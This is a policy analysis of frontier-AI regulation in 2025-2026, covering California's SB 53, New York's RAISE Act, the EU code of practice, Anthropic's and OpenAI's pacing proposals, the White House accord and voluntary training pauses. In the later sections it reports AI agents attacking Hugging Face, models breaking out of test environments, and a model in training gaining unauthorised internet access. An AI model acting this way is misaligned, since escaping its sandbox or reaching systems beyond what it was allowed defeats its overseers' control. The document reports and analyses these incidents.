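### SB 53 and the promise a company makes to itself

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" the companies' existing voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

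SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, these developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their mitigations, their security and their use of outside evaluators. They must also publish a report on each new model they release and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

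None of this requires a company to stop anything. A developer could release a model that tested far over the developer's own threshold, as long as the developer had described its assessment honestly and followed its framework.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise to halt at a threshold becomes legally enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, a provision similar to the revision clause in the Seoul commitments. The law also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, since a company is unlikely to be penalized for breaking a vague one.

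Companies can also keep their strongest promises out of their compliance documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It weakened that policy two months later. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the law's heavier duties.

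Developers accepted SB 53 much more easily than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had helped to pass SB 53 because the risks in 2025 were still too unclear for anything beyond transparency. He admitted to mixed feelings about SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events through June 2026, found that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that copied what companies already did became law.

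### New York's bar on unsafe releases

New York came closer than California to keeping a conditional stop in law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under the bill, as under SB 1047, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper called the duty to put safeguards in place before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

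Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year. New York governors often sign bills on this condition. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January and passed it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

The amendment removed the bar on unsafe deployment, which had been part of a signed statute for 14 weeks. It also deleted the audits and the special protections for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley found much of the new wording identical or nearly identical to California's.

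New York's amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, charge the large developers for its costs and write further rules. The office could ask for more reports, but it would need new legislation before it could order a company to hold back a model.

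### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this class. The act does not spell out how developers should meet these duties, so the European Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio as one of the chairs, to write a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are law, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets them.

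The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, a developer works through the following steps.

1. It sets risk tiers in advance, defined by measurable model capabilities. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached.
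2. It decides which tiers are acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for faulty tests and for people who find better ways to draw out a dangerous ability.
3. It evaluates the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, both for each danger and overall.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it does not go ahead until mitigations have made it acceptable. It may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
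5. It then repeats the whole assessment.

The fourth step, like paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, applies to development and use as well as release. It is better drafted than that paragraph because it covers foreseeable risks and models already on sale. If one more training run would put a firm's model in an unacceptable tier, the firm could not wait for the next test result before acting.

Developers still set the criteria, but they have to explain and justify them, and they must send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. SaferAI and METR could only assess published documents, and companies could ignore their assessments. The AI Office can require companies to answer its questions.

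Most of the leading developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. IBM and Cohere also signed. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. In all, nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories accepted the safety chapter.

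In Europe, developers accepted a conditional stop backed by a regulator, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all fought SB 1047. Several things probably explain the difference. The AI Act already applied to the companies, so refusing the code would not have freed them from its duties, and signing gave them a simpler way to show compliance. The code also let each company set its own tiers, while under SB 1047 a court could have decided what risk was unreasonable. The companies' conduct in Europe suggests that they will accept a stop that is coming anyway, but it is much weaker evidence that they wanted one.

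The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

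The AI Act is weakest on training because it does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to stop a training run outside Europe using the code alone. Its powers are strongest when a company wants to sell a model. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level a month after those powers took effect, but the most consequential decisions in August were about training and internal use.

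### Utah, Illinois and Washington

In the United States, the White House opposed even bills that would not have halted AI development. Utah's HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, along with child protection plans for popular chatbots, and to report incidents within 15 days. It would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though that contest was about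 much besides AI.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with Anthropic's support. Amodei groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency legislation, which a company can satisfy by disclosing information, without holding back a model.

The administration wanted a single federal law to displace the states' rules. On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers to report incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also have suspended the California, New York and Illinois laws on model development for three years. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the suspension.

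Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers models above 10^26 operations. Its most contested clause would bar states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill to let states keep stricter laws and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The reported provisions would give the government more information, but none orders a halt. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

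Mark Warner's Senate package goes further in one respect. His Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Early access could allow the agency to warn of dangers.

### Amodei asks for a power to block

On 10 June 2026 Amodei asked Congress for the kind of binding rules Anthropic had resisted in 2024. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks, and that the risks were now definite enough to justify such rules. He proposed a system based on aviation, in which companies would have to submit powerful models to outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse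 the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published the same day. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish risk reports on their models at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each. An agency could act in four situations: the required documents were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

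The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offered these powers as options and suggested several limits on them. The two most important are that the agency might have to go to court for any remedy, with temporary orders allowed in an emergency, and that it might be able to act only on the four listed failings, not on its own view of the risk.

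Under the second limit, the evaluator would effectively decide whether the agency could act. If the agency's scientists thought that a model could help terrorists, but the developer and its evaluator both rated the danger low after a thorough review, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic recognized that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. That would help a good deal if there are enough qualified evaluators, but Anthropic conceded that there is no mature field of them.

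Anthropic's framework is also less like aviation regulation than Amodei's essay suggests, because a regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. Under the framework, developers would publish a system card when they released a model, but the evaluator would review the periodic risk report, which could come months later. The fourth ground for action concerns the risk from models "as deployed". Legislators who wanted to stop a dangerous first release would need to add a requirement for evaluation before release.

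Even so, Anthropic had moved a long way from 2024, when it worried about injunctions before harm occurred, to proposing bans on release before harm occurred. The change came roughly when its letter to Newsom had predicted that stricter rules might make sense, which was in two or three years. It also fits Anthropic's February 2026 argument about careless rivals, since a law would bind them too. But Anthropic risked little by asking for such a law when Congress was unlikely to pass it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own position. Anthropic took more of a risk when it urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law in their place, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to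 block state AI laws* (2026) reported, because President Trump had asked Congress to override them.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before. It too relied on outside evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluators could not block a release. The institute added that most of what the proposal needed to work had yet to be built, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

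The US government soon showed that it could stop a release without a new law. By 18 June the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's latest models. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that a bipartisan group of House members wanted to know whether other companies should expect the same. Officials cited a way to bypass the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the department restored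 access to Mythos 5 for about 100 users.

This was the closest any American developer had come to a compulsory stop, but it had few of the protections in Anthropic's framework. The government had published no threshold beforehand and had applied the restriction to only one company. The episode also undercut the claim, common since 2023, that the United States has no means of stopping a model, though the country has no rule about when to do so. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the incoming Congress to give the government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

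| Measure | Trigger | Required stop | Judge | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm from a covered model | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation | Developer, then attorney general and courts | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Thresholds the developer sets | None, unless the developer's own framework promises one | Developer; the state enforces honesty and compliance | In force since January 2026 |
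| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No deployment | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Replaced after 14 weeks |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Thresholds the developer sets | None | Developer; a state office collects reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk the developer's criteria make unacceptable | No development, release or use until the risk is acceptable | Developer, then European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
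| Illinois SB 315 | Not a stopping rule | None; a transparency law | Not applicable | Passed, 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Training above 10^26 operations | None | Not applicable | Died in the state Senate, 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations | None in the provisions reported | Not applicable | Under revision, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Possible ban on further releases; limits on released models in extreme cases | Independent evaluator, then an agency or court | Proposal only |

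## The 2026 calls to slow down and how governments answered

While American legislators were removing conditional stops from their bills, the Future of Life Institute again called for an immediate one. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon.

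Unlike the pause letter, this statement had a rule for restarting, but the institute did not say how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. It was also unclear what a company would have to stop, because no existing model was superintelligent and the statement included no test for when work on a better chatbot becomes work on superintelligence. A developer could have agreed to the statement and still started its next training run on schedule.

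Among American officials, Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to taking up the demand. By September 2026 he was pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz presented Sanders's plan as the sort of crackdown the companies hoped to avoid by offering to slow down themselves.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

In June, Anthropic raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. It pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Dario Amodei wanted "to keep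 going full speed ahead".

In late July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have now signed. It warns that companies might soon automate AI research, that capabilities might then exceed anyone's ability to control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that governments and companies would need to pace automated AI development.

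The statement is a request for tools, so an engineer could sign it and still launch a record-breaking training run without contradicting herself. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that it was written with the regulatory climate in mind. The cautious wording probably helped attract signatures from industry leaders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

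Some signatories wanted to go further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

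In the statement, the employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sundar Pichai had said much the same about Google in 2023 but proposed nothing to change it. The employees added that there was no way to check whether everyone else had slowed.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

By September Amodei was asking for the slowdown itself. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he argued that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what could go wrong. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that slowing down might give companies "an extra year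 or two before models reach critical levels of capability" to work on alignment.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices in training as well as in finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
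3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The second step would slow development. The first would not do so by itself, but it could make the second checkable, because evaluators with the same access as staff would know if a company had secretly started a large training run. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from an American law firm, lists what developers might agree to limit: the computation used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would need to pass set alignment tests before continuing.

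The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

### What the other executives agreed to

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, which covers the first step. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying an offering was a real sacrifice, but not a commitment to train models more slowly. Outlook India noted that Anthropic, meanwhile, had confidentially submitted a draft filing for its own public offering.

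Elon Musk's "Dario is right" was more surprising, since he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But he promised nothing, and his later remark that research was unlikely to slow contradicts the essay's main request. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through", but he did not commit Google to evaluators or limits.

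Mark Zuckerberg was not among the four laboratory leaders who publicly supported pacing that Saturday. At the end of the month, he publicly welcomed the White House accord, calling it "a significant positive step" because the laboratories had promised internal controls and audits, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reported. These were checks on each company's models, whereas Meta's chief scientist had asked for tools to slow frontier development.

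### Trump, Sacks and Congress

President Trump rejected the proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and, according to The New Indian Express, asked whether business leaders had ever before wanted rules that would ruin them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". By 25 September Trump was calling for the country to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this position put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

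David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His dare has some force, because an executive who believes that a botnet could seize the internet within a year has reason to slow his own company whatever Washington does. But it does not address Amodei's reason for involving the government, which was that companies may not legally be able to slow down together.

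Congressional leaders were not ready to legislate either. Berkowitz wrote that legislators were begging the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session and do something about AI before the midterm elections. On 29 September, after a White House lunch with technology executives, Johnson said that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel on this", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He promised further deliberation but did not promise a bill. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

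The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a pared-down bill that would have created an AI safety board and given it access to new models 45 days before release. He needed unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said Congress should not act hastily, that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on a bill on catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether anyone should trust companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history to restrain themselves.

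### China and the European Union

The most hostile published reply from China came from Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes its view that Amodei wanted "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in the same essay that proposed cooperation with Beijing. He sees the controls as making a slowdown feasible, because a longer American lead leaves more time to slow down before China catches up, but a Chinese official has little reason to join a pause designed to keep China behind. Chinese academics had also been reading Anthropic's proposals as strategy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai traced Anthropic's June call for a global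 pause back to the company's earlier red lines on military work and its reports on threats, which it treated as groundwork for policy advocacy.

The European Union already had part of what the second step would need, since the Commission could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. But the EU's rules address the risk of each model separately. Business Standard noted that neither these rules nor the state laws in California and New York limit how quickly models can improve themselves, which was Amodei's main worry.

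### Why the companies could not simply agree

Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or waivers of antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as so harmful that they are illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm, and the choice between these two approaches usually determines the outcome.

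If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would begin a training run above a certain size before March, customers would get better models later, and a court could call that a plain restriction on output. Holland & Knight thought that after such a ruling, no safety justification was likely to save the agreement. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own schedule, but they might not slow down at all. The existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection.

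Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already treated antitrust as a major obstacle to coordinated pausing in 2023. In 2026, unlike then, several chief executives were publicly willing to discuss limits. A government that wanted them to try coordinating could easily have helped by announcing which agreements it would not prosecute, although competitors or customers could still have sued.

### The White House accord

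On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The others were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out its four layers. Each company agreed to:

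- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep the models from hacking other systems;
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company remedies any problems.

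None of the four layers includes a condition for stopping, a risk threshold, or a rule about what happens to a model while the company fixes a problem. If an auditor reported that a model still in training kept reaching networks it should not, the board committee would have to see that someone fixed this, but training could continue in the meantime. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could get a clean report.

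All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, Nvidia in 2025 and the others at the outset, so they had already promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on stopping but stronger on oversight, because Seoul let companies decide whether to involve outsiders at all. It also adopts the least disruptive part of Amodei's plan, outside evaluation, but does not require that evaluators have permanent or employee-like access.

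In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written two weeks later, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation. He added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord had no dates at first. The administration set up a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on milestones, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

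| Deadline | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will check, which is a little odd. The controls are to cover "critical areas", which had not yet been fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing the news site Semafor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Even so, journalists and legislators can check dated promises more easily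 than undated ones, and the governments at Seoul never got this far with their own promise of shared thresholds.

### The stops that companies made

Meanwhile, developers had paused some of their work, mostly after their models had escaped from test environments or gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach. The table leaves out the restrictions on Astra.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who could check |
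| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The July attack on Hugging Face, together with the Astra finding | Some reinforcement learning, mainly for models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
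| Anthropic, announced 30 November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and embedded evaluators if they have full access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Finishing a model that advances the frontier | Using that model for research on improving later ones | 14 days each time | The same |

By 30 July Altman was saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he called the breach the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Anthropic described its summer pauses in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the August pauses at both companies as a direct result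 of the employees' statement. That is possible, but the incidents are enough to explain the pauses, and the statement had not asked anyone to pause.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had stopped the training run in which the model gained unauthorised internet access, and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Business Standard also attributed it to the unauthorised internet access, which makes that explanation more likely, though the earlier incidents may have influenced how strongly OpenAI reacted. The pause was immediate, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that OpenAI alone would judge.

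The delay of pretraining until January was different because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei wanted more time to improve the model's security and alignment. This is the closest any leading developer has come to doing what the pause letter asked, because it postponed the training of a more powerful model before there was any evidence that the model was dangerous. But the delay was six weeks, not the six months in the letter, smaller-scale research continued, and no other company joined.

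Anthropic's 14-day wait is modest too. Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each model and uses each one to help build the next. If all work on the successor stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and the 90 days that Amodei wants in law would lengthen it by 75 percent. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

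Outsiders had little way to confirm any of this in August. If the promised evaluators get employee-like access, they could confirm the November measures, since someone working inside Anthropic would know whether pretraining had begun. The 14-day wait would be harder to check because it depends on what hundreds of researchers ask a model to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the promise of access has not been entirely kept. He writes that companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some access to protect their intellectual property.

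### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei announced the delay alongside five principles for federal legislation. He wanted independent audits of companies' risk assessments, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training as well as their release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. That goes further than the framework Anthropic had published in June, under which an agency might have banned further releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

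Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it, so society should limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

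OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model predicts a passage of *n* words one at a time and gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and decided to publish its own scores over time although they are commercially sensitive.

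Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, but it has serious problems as a threshold. Scores depend on the test passage and on how each company divides text into units. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that they are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its score. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Scores also do not show how a model compares with people, which is what the limit is supposed to control.

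The main difference between the two proposals is that the law decides under Amodei's, while OpenAI's depends on standards agreed between the laboratories. Diario TI noted that OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply. If the standards amounted to an agreement to hold back better models, they might also raise the antitrust problem that Amodei had wanted the government to solve.

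### Objections to pacing

Critics on the right thought the incumbents were writing rules for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued in October that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this, because it would apply only to developers with very large revenues or research budgets. The magazine had a stronger complaint about evaluators. It reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and an evaluator with that much money at stake has a reason not to upset its client. The White House accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor.

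Other critics doubted that anyone could verify a slowdown. The New Indian Express column responded to Amodei's comparison with the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. It argued that satellites could count missiles, but that nobody looking at a data centre from outside could tell whether its computers were building the next model or helping people with recipes. Embedded evaluators might solve this for American companies, but they would not help with China unless Beijing let them in, so the objection is strongest against the third step.

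The column also drew on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The columnist thought that Amodei was assuming the last case and trying to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, so talks with Beijing about the danger might do more good than cutting its chip supply. The model treats each country as a single player, although both have several competing developers, so it gives a reason to try such talks but does not prove that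 they would work.

Mowshowitz, who wants much more than pacing, concentrated on what Amodei left out. In September Amodei had put a full pause at the top of his ladder of international agreements, but in November he rejected pausing. The two positions are compatible if Amodei's only objection is that China would not join. Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Mowshowitz also doubted the promise that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, because Amodei had not explained how the company would find that out.

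The task force's meeting on 3 December was the first between the administration and the accord's signatories after these proposals. The milestones announced that day include no power to block training and no waiting period. The White House did address another Anthropic announcement from 30 November, that its models had helped find a new method relevant to a type of encryption. Officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

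### How the answers differ from those of 2023

In 2023 the White House avoided taking a position on the pause. When asked about the letter, Karine Jean-Pierre described work on regulation. In 2026 President Trump directly refused the request to slow down. The stated reason against slowing down had hardly changed, as Richard Blumenthal had worried that "the world won't wait" and Bessent and Trump worried about a Chinese lead.

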